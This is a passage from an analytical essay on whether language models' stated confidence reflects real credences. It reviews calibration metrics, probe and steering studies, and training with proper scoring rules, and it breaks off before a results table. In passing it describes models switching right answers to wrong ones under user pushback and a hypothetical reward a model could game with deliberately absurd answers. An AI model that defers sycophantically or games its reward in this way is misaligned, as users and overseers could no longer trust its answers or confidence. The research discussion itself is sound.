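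A model can score very well just by recognising the kind of question it is answering. The human volunteer was right on 92% of the spatial questions, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Suppose a model had the same accuracies and always stated the figure for that kind of question as its confidence. Its ECE would be 0, its AUROC would be about 0.81, and its Brier score would be about 0.157, well below the 0.224 it would get by always stating its overall accuracy. Yet it would state 88% for both correct and incorrect calculations, because it would have no information about a particular answer beyond the kind of question.

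Unlike model A, this model can separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones, so neither ECE nor AUROC would expose it. A tester who suspected such a rule could calculate AUROC separately for each kind of question, and it would fall to 0.5. But the rule might instead use the length of the question or how common its words are, and nobody can test for every feature a model might use. For Tang, whether a credence is justified depends on its ground, and two models that rely on quite different grounds can give the same answers with the same confidences. Researchers can also look for evidence inside models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence point in almost unrelated directions.

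## Whether stated confidence reports a state inside the model

A theory of justified credence applies to a language model only if the model has credences. Calibration scores alone can't show whether it does. Philosophers have tried to say what would count as a credence in a model, and researchers have begun to trace where stated confidence comes from.

### Attributing credences to models

Researchers often write that a model is, say, 95% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers mean such statements literally, whether they could be true, and whether the usual methods support them.

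They think researchers generally mean it literally. The claim is about a film, so it can't be shorthand for a claim about which token is likely to come next. The claim could mean only that we can extract a useful number from the model. But many of these researchers say they want honest models, whose statements match their internal states, and some warn that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That warning would be pointless if they cared only about calibrated numbers.

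Taken literally, talk of a model's credences refers to mental states that help to cause its behaviour, the same kind of state as a person's credences. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have such states. The best argument is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might explain this too. Researchers can also predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. Keeling and Street point out that this needn't indicate belief, since the prediction would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions. Even a belief-like state might be all-or-nothing,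 in which case it wouldn't be a credence, because credences come in degrees.

If models do have credences, the methods for measuring them may still fail. A model picks each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so it could have stated a different confidence. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence. This randomness is a weak objection by itself, because a bathroom scale that varies by a pound still measures weight. If a model states between 93% and 97% in nearly all of 100 runs, randomness has little effect on the confidence it states.

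Keeling and Street have a better objection to counting repeated answers. How often a model gives each answer depends on temperature, a setting the user chooses that makes likely tokens more or less dominant. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it would say "Yes" about 94% of the time, and at 2 about 67%. Changing the temperature doesn't change what the model believes, if it believes anything. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but still see no positive reason to think the frequencies would then reflect a credence.

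Token probabilities are also hard to convert into credences, because they apply to words, while credences apply to propositions. Suppose we ask a model whether Fincher directed the film, and it gives 0.5 to "Yes", 0.1 to "Sure", 0.2 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and the rest to irrelevant tokens. Its credence might be 0.5, or 0.6 if we count both "Yes" and "Sure", or 0.75 if we then divide by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No". All three figures leave out "Probably", and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with a 50% chance of saying "Yes". Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

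### Whether the number is just more text

Some sceptics think a language model has no confidence to measure. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. If so, the "80%" after an answer is only more generated text, like the answer itself. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

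In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that Shanahan infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for knowing things, but we track the truth in some areas because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

This reply seems right, but it shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) go further in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. They treat dispositions to act as a separate part of the question. But a model could represent that Paris is in France without representing it to any particular degree, and it could have a degree of confidence without reporting it. We therefore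 have to investigate each model to find out whether its "80%" reports a degree of confidence.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

We can measure people's credences by offering them bets or paying them according to a proper scoring rule. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can read and alter every number inside an open model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable. They propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

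The first is accuracy. On questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the state should mostly be right, or score well on a strictly proper scoring rule if it comes in degrees. The reason is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only for beliefs that are reasonable given the model's evidence, but decided that this is much harder to test and explains less about success. Their choice suits the search for beliefs better than it suits a theory of justification. A model whose developers had trained it on carefully constructed lies would be like the demon's victim. It might respond sensibly to all its evidence, yet its beliefs would fail this condition. (They allow that reasonableness might be the better test for models trained on specially made data.)

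A signal inside a model can separate true sentences from false ones accurately without representing truth, because other properties can coincide with truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found internal signals that separated the two with over 80% accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%.

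A belief-like state should also be coherent. It should assign degrees of confidence that obey the rules of probability, stay the same when we reword a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". We can test this without knowing which sentences are true. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence alone is also too weak a condition, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be roughly coherent.

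According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), work by Freedman and Toni (2025) suggests that models can't report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. This could mean that their credences are incoherent, that the reports don't match their credences, or that the models have no credences. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Hase and colleagues raise the prior question of whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. If they do, an incoherent model has made a mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein instead treat enough incoherence as a reason to stop attributing beliefs to the model.

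Herrmann and Levinstein's third condition is uniformity, which they call a pragmatic requirement. A model meets it if it encodes truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading its beliefs about cities also works for numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, because the encoding seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Uniformity is the least convincing of the conditions as a test of whether beliefs exist, because a model that encoded truth differently for every subject would be hard for us to read but might still have beliefs.

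Finally, the model must use the state as one uses a belief. If we altered whatever encodes "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model treated it as false, and the model then recommended taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence of such use. This is difficult to test in general, because what a person or a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. For example, a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest person does, but uses them to deceive.

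### How probes and steering work

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To build a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly, researchers record the model's activations on many questions, find the weights that best predict which questions it gets right, and test the probe on new questions. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the prediction depends on how far the activations lie along it.

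A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A student's pulse might predict which exam questions they will get wrong, although the student never consults it.

Steering tests whether a state inside the model affects its stated confidence. Researchers might take the average activations when a model states high confidence, subtract the average when it states low confidence, and add some multiple of the difference while the model generates text. If the stated numbers rise, that direction in activation space affects them. But it may not represent the model's credence, just as pushing a fuel gauge's needle changes the reading whether or not the gauge is connected to the tank. To show that it does, we also need evidence that the same state normally varies with how good the answer is.

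### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miao and Ungar, used both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. To estimate how likely a model was to get a question right, they had it answer 50 times. They then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from activations recorded just before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with that share after they grouped similar questions. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when they asked it to rate its chances without solving the problem.

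The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the probes' directions are close to unrelated.

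The two signals can still be correlated even if their directions are at right angles. On a plot of height against weight, the axes are at right angles, but taller people still tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared larger sets of directions. The highest correlation they found between combinations of the two kinds of signal was 0.40. When they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the probe for stated confidence kept at least 96% of its predictive power. The signals seem to be weakly related and mostly separate, at least in that model.

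Finding the directions by subtracting average activations instead gave a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When Miao and Ungar also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may mislead, because they asked for the rating first and recorded the activations before the model had done any reasoning. The request for a solution seems to have lowered the cosine.

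Steering changed what the models stated. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence went from 45% to 86% with a strong push upwards and to 18% with an equal push downwards. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it:

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
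| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar conclude that these models have the knowledge they need to state calibrated confidence but fail to use it. The improvement in calibration supports only part of this conclusion. The researchers trained the probe on a record of which answers were right, then steered the model to print the probe's number. They could have printed that number themselves without steering. The improvement therefore shows that the activations contain information about accuracy, which the probe had already shown.

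If the accuracy signal is a credence, it is also unclear what it is a credence in. Miao and Ungar recorded it before the model had produced an answer, so it can't be confidence in a particular answer. It might be a belief about the model's own ability, or it might only reflect features that make a question hard, such as the amount of algebra. In that case it would be more like the student's pulse than a belief.

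### Confidence formed before anyone asks for it

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied a model's confidence in an answer it had already given. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where they work. They asked whether the model works out its confidence only when prompted, or forms an assessment while answering, stores it, and retrieves it later.

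They could separate these because a model's activations at one token depend only on that token and earlier ones. Their prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break, and then the request for confidence, so the activations at the line break could not depend on the request.

Steering at the line break raised or lowered Gemma's stated confidence, while steering at the very next token had no effect. The researchers then scrambled the model's activations for the answer, which reduced its stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered part of the lost confidence. They also took the activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence and put them into one with high stated confidence. The model then stated lower confidence for the second question, even though the question and its answer were unchanged.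 The drop was larger than when they swapped activations between two high-confidence questions.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues stopped the model from drawing on certain earlier tokens just before it stated its confidence. Blocking the question and answer changed the stated number about 10% of the time, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed it about 21% of the time. The difference was modest and appeared only with a short prompt, perhaps because a longer prompt let the information reach the output in other ways. The researchers describe stored confidence as the main mechanism but not the only one. They found a similar role for the line break in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering.

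The stored assessment contains more than a summary of the token probabilities, which explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Gemma's stated confidence was still slightly less accurate than its average token probability, corrected for length, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

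These experiments are good evidence against the view that the number is always just text that suits the prompt. Gemma's number depends on an internal state that responds to the answer and exists before the request. To count as a credence, the state should also affect other behavior, such as by leading the model to correct itself. Kumaran and colleagues say later work suggests that the same position also plays a role in detecting errors. They did not test whether the state obeys the rules of probability.

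### Whether the two findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues' measurements don't conflict with Miao and Ungar's, even though the first paper seems to have found self-assessment where the second found a failure to report. Kumaran and colleagues show where stated confidence comes from, while Miao and Ungar show how weakly it is related to a signal for accuracy. Similarly, a doctor can remember and faithfully report an opinion formed during an examination, even if that opinion is a poor guide to the diagnosis. The experiments also differ in whether the model had answered before rating its confidence. They mostly used different models, though both tested versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

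The interpretations are harder to reconcile. The model may have two internal states, a stored assessment that it reports and a signal predicting its accuracy that it mostly doesn't report. Whether the stated number misreports the model's credence depends on which state, if either, is the credence. By Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the stored assessment does better on use, because altering it changes what the model states, but the other signal may do better on accuracy. I think use should count for more here, because a signal that doesn't affect what a model says or does isn't its opinion, however well it predicts the model's mistakes. Miao and Ungar haven't shown whether the model uses the accuracy signal.

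### Comparing words with internal confidence

A study of faithfulness, meaning agreement between expressed and internal confidence, needs a measure of the internal side. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used three. They studied models that write out long chains of reasoning, and compared the words with the internal measures step by step:

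- One measure combines token probabilities within a step, weighted using the model's activations, with a running total from earlier steps.
- Another looks at the most likely candidates for each next token and is higher when one of them dominates.
- For the third, the model continues ten times from the same point, and another model judges what share of the continuations agree with the original step.

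A judge model also scored how decisively each step was worded, from 0 to 1. A step's faithfulness is 1 minus the absolute difference between its decisiveness and its internal confidence, so a step with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 has a faithfulness of 0.7.

Gani and colleagues tested seven models and found that expressing confidence faithfully was a problem for all three measures. Training models to reason didn't by itself improve it, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed. But the measures often disagreed about the same reasoning. These are averages for two models, one on olympiad mathematics (AIME) and one on Humanity's Last Exam:

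| | DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 0.628 | 0.112 |
| Decisiveness of words | 0.834 | 0.545 |
| Confidence from activations and token probabilities | 0.763 | 0.820 |
| Confidence from dominance of likely tokens | 0.909 | 0.607 |
| Confidence from repeated continuations | 0.734 | 0.700 |

DeepSeek's words sound too confident by two of the measures and not confident enough by the other. QwQ's words sound too cautious by all three, although it got only 11% of the answers right. If it had matched its words to any of these measures, it would have sounded more confident still. (The measures concern individual steps, so we shouldn't expect them to equal the share of correct answers, but readers may well take confident steps as a sign of a correct answer.)

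The scale of the measures is also partly conventional. Gani and colleagues divide the second measure by 8 and cap it at 1 to get a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by 10 would lower every uncapped value by a fifth, and DeepSeek's words might then seem too confident by all three measures. The faithfulness scores, which averaged between 0.66 and 0.78 for these two models, are also hard to interpret. A model that always sounded 0.5 certain, whatever its internal confidence, would score 0.75 if that confidence varied evenly from 0 to 1.

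Keeling and Street's worry about confusing uncertainty over tokens with uncertainty over propositions applies here too. A model may split its probability between "so" and "therefore" without any uncertainty about the conclusion. A low faithfulness score shows that the model's stated confidence doesn't match a particular measure. It shows that the model has misreported its credence only if the measure captures that credence.

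### Misreported credences and reports without credences

Stated confidence can fail to report a model's credences in two ways. The model may have calibrated credences but misreport them, or it may state calibrated numbers without having any credences to report.

Gemma 3 4B may misreport its confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, while a probe of its activations reached 0.837. If the probe measures the model's credence, that credence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does.

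If a model misreports its confidence, the theories of justification are unaffected, but we lose most of our evidence for applying them. Dunn's theory assesses the process that produces credences, and that process could still be perfectly reliable in a model that always stated 95%. For Tang and Pettigrew, the credence must match the frequency of truth given its ground, and a false report changes neither the credence nor that frequency. Incoherent reports also wouldn't show that a model breaks the rules Beddor wants reliabilists to explain.

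The verdicts change if the stored assessment is the credence and the accuracy signal is evidence the model has but ignores. Tang would say the credence is unjustified, provided the ignored evidence supports a different number. Pettigrew could say it is justified given the ground the model used, but not given its most inclusive ground. Dunn could still count the process as reliable if its outputs matched the frequencies. But if the accuracy signal is like the student's pulse, the model isn't ignoring evidence, so none of the three has to fault it for not using the signal.

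The line of code that adds "70% confident" to every answer is the simplest case of a calibrated report with no credence behind it. If a system's reports separate right answers from wrong ones, something inside it must carry that information, but this could be a state whose only function is to select a number. In one study, Gemma 3 4B was trained to state confidence that reflected how often its sampled answers were correct. Its AUROC rose to 0.774, though it almost always stated either 5% or 95%. The study cautions that this doesn't show any change in the model's underlying capacity for self-assessment.

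If the model has no credence, it has none that the theories could count as justified or unjustified. Dunn's theory is the easiest to misapply, because we can calculate a calibration score from any list of numbers and truth values. Tang's and Pettigrew's theories at least require us to ask what the credence is based on. Goldman's original theory might still apply to the model's answers, if the model believes them in an all-or-nothing way.

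A model's stated confidence, if calibrated, can also justify a user's credence, as a barometer reading can. If answers marked "80%" are right 80% of the time, a user who gives such an answer a credence of 0.8 meets Tang's first condition, whether or not the model believes anything. She may fail his second condition if she knows that the model does worse on questions like hers.

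## Experiments that change the evidence, the questions or the training

A model can get the same calibration score by assessing each answer or by learning how often it gets similar questions right, and AUROC doesn't always distinguish the two. To learn more, researchers have given models new evidence, asked them different questions or trained them in different ways, then checked how their confidence changed.

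### Asking again, agreeing and contradicting

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B and followed each answer with one of several messages. The first answers, 119 right and 81 wrong, were the same whichever message followed, so only the message differed.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers put right (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Change in stated confidence |
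|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | −0.10 |
| "Wrong", with no alternative | 12 | 71 | −0.16 |
| Right answer, stated plainly | 57 | 10 | −0.08 |
| Wrong answer, stated plainly | 1 | 77 | −0.14 |
| "Wrong", plus the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 |
| "Wrong", plus a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 |

(At least 80% of the 15 losses after a true correction were marking errors.)

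The model's stated confidence didn't track the evidence in the messages. It fell by 0.10 when the user agreed with an answer, which is some evidence that the answer is right, and by the same amount when the user asked it to answer again, which is no evidence. After a true correction, the share of right answers rose from 59.5% to 84.5%, but stated confidence fell by 0.15. Tran attributes these falls to the length of the conversation. They are also specific to this model, as Phi-4's stated confidence moved the other way after all four of the main messages.

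The answers themselves did change in response to what the user said, though it's less clear that they responded to the truth. When the user only stated an answer, the model seems to have copied it indiscriminately, since a right answer corrected 70% of the model's wrong ones and a wrong answer displaced 65% of its right ones. When the user also said that the model was wrong, right answers corrected 80% and wrong answers displaced 25%. Tran concludes that the changes depend almost entirely on the answer in the message and hardly at all on the accusation. That conclusion fits the true corrections better than the false ones.

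Tran also tracked the probability the model gave to "true" when checking its own answer. When the model dropped a right answer for the user's wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average, so the check gave the user's answer an average probability of at most about 0.15. If the check measures a credence, the user changed the model's answer without persuading it. The check separated right answers from wrong ones about as well after the false corrections as before (AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.85), while the AUROC of the average token probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63.

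A probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether a first answer was right did worse. Tran left the probe unchanged after training. When the model was asked to answer again and repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.32, even on questions the probe had never seen, although the model had received no new evidence. The same thing happened with Llama-3-8B, but for four other models the result did not hold up on unseen questions. A signal that predicts accuracy in one situation may therefore track something else in another, such as whether the model is sticking to its answer. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the accuracy signals in the last section as credences.

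Most of these comparisons are exploratory. Tran had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. A later preregistered test on four models used evidence from documents instead of a user's word. Tran took questions that a model had got wrong twice and inserted one retrieved sentence. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, compared with 2% to 12% for sentences without it. The models therefore used relevant evidence, but they were worse at ignoring irrelevant evidence. Sentences without the answer made models abandon up to 70% of their right answers.

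Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured calibration before and after pushback, using messages drawn at random from a set of persuasive ones. These are the ECEs on trivia questions:

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.064, then 0.264 | 0.241, then 0.334 | 0.102, then 0.155 |
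| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.198, then 0.281 | 0.150, then 0.255 | 0.307, then 0.362 |
| Stated confidence | 0.220, then 0.417 | 0.436, then 0.582 | 0.264, then 0.309 |
| Model's check of its own answer | 0.229, then 0.325 | 0.314, then 0.383 | 0.257, then 0.274 |

Every signal got worse. Tran's results for Qwen2.5-7B show the same for token probability, whose ECE rose from 0.230 to 0.411 after a false correction, but the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.497 to 0.375. The model's stated confidence was about 0.3 below its accuracy both before and after, so the lower ECE is not much of an improvement. A change in ECE therefore reveals little about how a model responds to evidence. When a model gets fewer answers right and its confidence stays the same, its ECE rises if it was overconfident and falls if it was underconfident.

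The right response to these challenges is also unclear. How far someone should defer to a person who contradicts them depends on how often such people are right. Zhang and colleagues challenged right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge was no evidence that an answer was wrong, but the models had no way to detect this. A model that sensibly treated objections as usually having a reason behind them would have done badly here. That doesn't excuse all of the models' errors, though. In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's confidence rose after the pushback, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

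### Probabilities for a claim and its negation

Researchers can also test for coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief-like state, by asking a model logically related questions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels. For example, a pair of sentences is labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked Qwen3.8-27B whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. The probabilities of the two "yes" answers should add up to 1.

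The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Li and colleagues found that the sum was off by 0.293 on average when they used token probabilities, and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities. For the label meaning "follows from", the average token probabilities were 0.11 that it applied and 0.42 that it did not. The model rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Jev, a system the company TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text, was off by only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

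On average, the token probabilities for each pair added up to 0.264 less than 1, while the stated probabilities added up to 0.054 more than 1. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how the tester extracts the numbers, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has incoherent credences. Not all models fail this test, either. Li and colleagues cite a study by Pegah Imannezhad, Emmanuel Pothos and Andy Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

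Passing tests of both coherence and calibration is weak evidence of good judgement, because a system could do it without reading the texts. It could give a probability of 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation. Li and colleagues point out that such a system would pass all their tests of coherence. It would also be perfectly calibrated, because exactly a third of the claims that a label applies are true.

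Failing a coherence test is more informative than passing one. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, which links a probability to the cases that make it up. If a model gives a 0.3 chance that a storm front will arrive, a 0.9 chance of rain if it does and a 0.2 chance of rain if it doesn't, its probability of rain should be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and was a sign that the answer was wrong. A user could therefore use it to help identify answers to distrust without knowing the right ones.

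Such tests have to allow for small errors. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked probabilities that probes had extracted from models' activations against four conditions of coherence. No combination of model and subject met all four exactly in more than 0.206% of cases. But even a violation as small as one in a million would count as a failure, and hardly any person's credences would pass either, so the size of the violations matters more than whether there are any.

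### The generality problem for models

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, with a stated confidence of 0.8 each time. It gets 90 of the history questions right and 70 of the chemistry questions. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence is 0.1 too low in history and 0.1 too high in chemistry. With stated confidences of 0.9 in history and 0.7 in chemistry, its Brier score would improve from 0.16 to 0.15.

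A chemist who uses this model will find it overconfident, even though it is perfectly calibrated across all questions. That calibration depends on the mix of questions. If three in every four were about chemistry, only 75% of the answers would be right, and the model would be overconfident overall without having changed.

Whether a language model's confidence comes from a calibrated process depends on which process we mean, which is the generality problem again. We could assess the model, the model with its prompt, or the model on the kind of question it was asked.

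A model's frequency of right answers is defined only for a chosen set of questions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.064 on trivia questions and 0.073 on school science, but 0.241 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. None of these figures is more truly the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B than the others. There is a good case for specifying the prompt as well, because the model's output depends partly on it, and o3's calibration error changed a lot when the instructions asked for an explanation. But even with the prompt fixed, somebody still has to choose the questions.

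At the other extreme, we could assess the model on a single question. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. It was right all ten times on 48.2% of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. If the process we assess is the model answering one particular question, the calibrated confidence is usually close to 1 or 0, and a confidence of 0.8 is rarely calibrated. Pettigrew faced the same difficulty with Ida's credence about Darwin's birth, where the process covers only one proposition.

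Alston addressed the problem by finding the psychological mechanism and counting together the cases it handles the same way. This is easier to do with a model than with a person. A researcher can change a question's subject while keeping its length and style, then check whether the model's confidence changes. If it stays at 0.8, the subject doesn't affect the mechanism, so history and chemistry questions should be counted together, and the model counts as calibrated.

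But this rewards a mechanism for ignoring information. The model can detect that a question is about chemistry, so for Tang that fact is part of its total evidence. Its answers to chemistry questions are right only 70% of the time, so its credence of 0.8 is unjustified unless 0.7 is close enough. Dividing chemistry further, into organic and inorganic or into easy and hard, would give different frequencies again. Experiments can show which divisions a model's confidence follows, but not which it ought to follow.

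### Using a scoring rule as a reward

Training can make a model's confidence follow more of these divisions. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding right answers and nothing else. A lucky guess then earns as much as an answer the model could defend, and the model gains nothing by stating doubts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a proper scoring rule to the reward. Their method works as follows:

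1. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence q between 0 and 1.
2. A program compares the answer with the key and sets z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The reward is z − (q − z)², which is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence.
4. The model produces several outputs for the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

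Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 0.7 and 0.40 when it states 1. When q equals p, the expected reward simplifies to p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The point for correctness is essential because a model rewarded only by the Brier term could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0. Under the combined reward, that answer gets 0, which is less than the expected reward for any honest attempt. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it would not work as well here. An answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is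 lower than the absurd answer's 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties can work if the reward for correctness is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question and removed one or both of the relevant ones from two thirds of the questions. Sometimes, therefore, the model had the evidence it needed, and sometimes it didn't. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it hadn't trained on:

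| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy (62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0%). Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the other model for an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

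### Whether training improved discrimination

Because relabelling a model's confidences can fix its calibration but not its discrimination, we should check whether training improved discrimination too.

Damani and colleagues' reward improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, from chance level to an AUROC of 0.69. The improvement in calibration is more striking but means less. The model trained for correctness alone got 37% of the answers wrong and had a Brier score of 0.37, as it would if it always claimed to be certain. If it had always stated 63% confidence, its score would have been 0.23. The model trained with the new reward scored 0.21, so most of the gain in Brier score required no ability to assess individual answers.

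On the unfamiliar questions, the model ranked its answers about as well as on HotpotQA (discrimination was 0.68), but its stated confidence no longer matched how often it was right, and the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. This makes sense if the reward had tuned its confidence to its accuracy on HotpotQA. Its confidence was also less coherent on the unfamiliar questions, where its confidences in conflicting answers to the same question, given on different attempts, often added up to more than 1. On HotpotQA they added up to about 1.

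It is unclear which cues the model had learned to use. It could have achieved some discrimination by checking whether the relevant paragraphs were missing. Doing so would count as responding to evidence, but it is a narrower skill than judging its own reasoning. It also can't be the whole explanation, because most of the unfamiliar sets had no paragraphs to check.

The preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* failed. It trained the model on examples of answers with stated confidences, rather than with a reward. The confidence for each question depended on how many of ten sampled answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model errors, the experiment used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, but this removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model learned to say 95%,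 its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. This result was a reason to stop under the preregistered rules.

The AUROC of 0.774 in the last section came from a second, unregistered attempt that used all 2,000 questions. As a control, the author trained another copy on the same answers with the confidences shuffled, and its AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement in discrimination must have come from the real confidences. Calibration was still poor. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The skill transferred only partly to a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, where the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

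Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a related obstacle to training with rewards. Before training, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Rewards can only reinforce what a model does, so if it states 30% once in a thousand answers, training has almost no chance to make 30% more common, however well it would have scored. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it.

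Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before the rewards begin. The model answers each question 50 times. Each response then gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers to that question and the response's own mark of 1 or 0. If 60% of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which still averages 0.6. The researchers use equally many examples of each target, and they don't train the model to imitate the reasoning in wrong answers. These are the average results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics:

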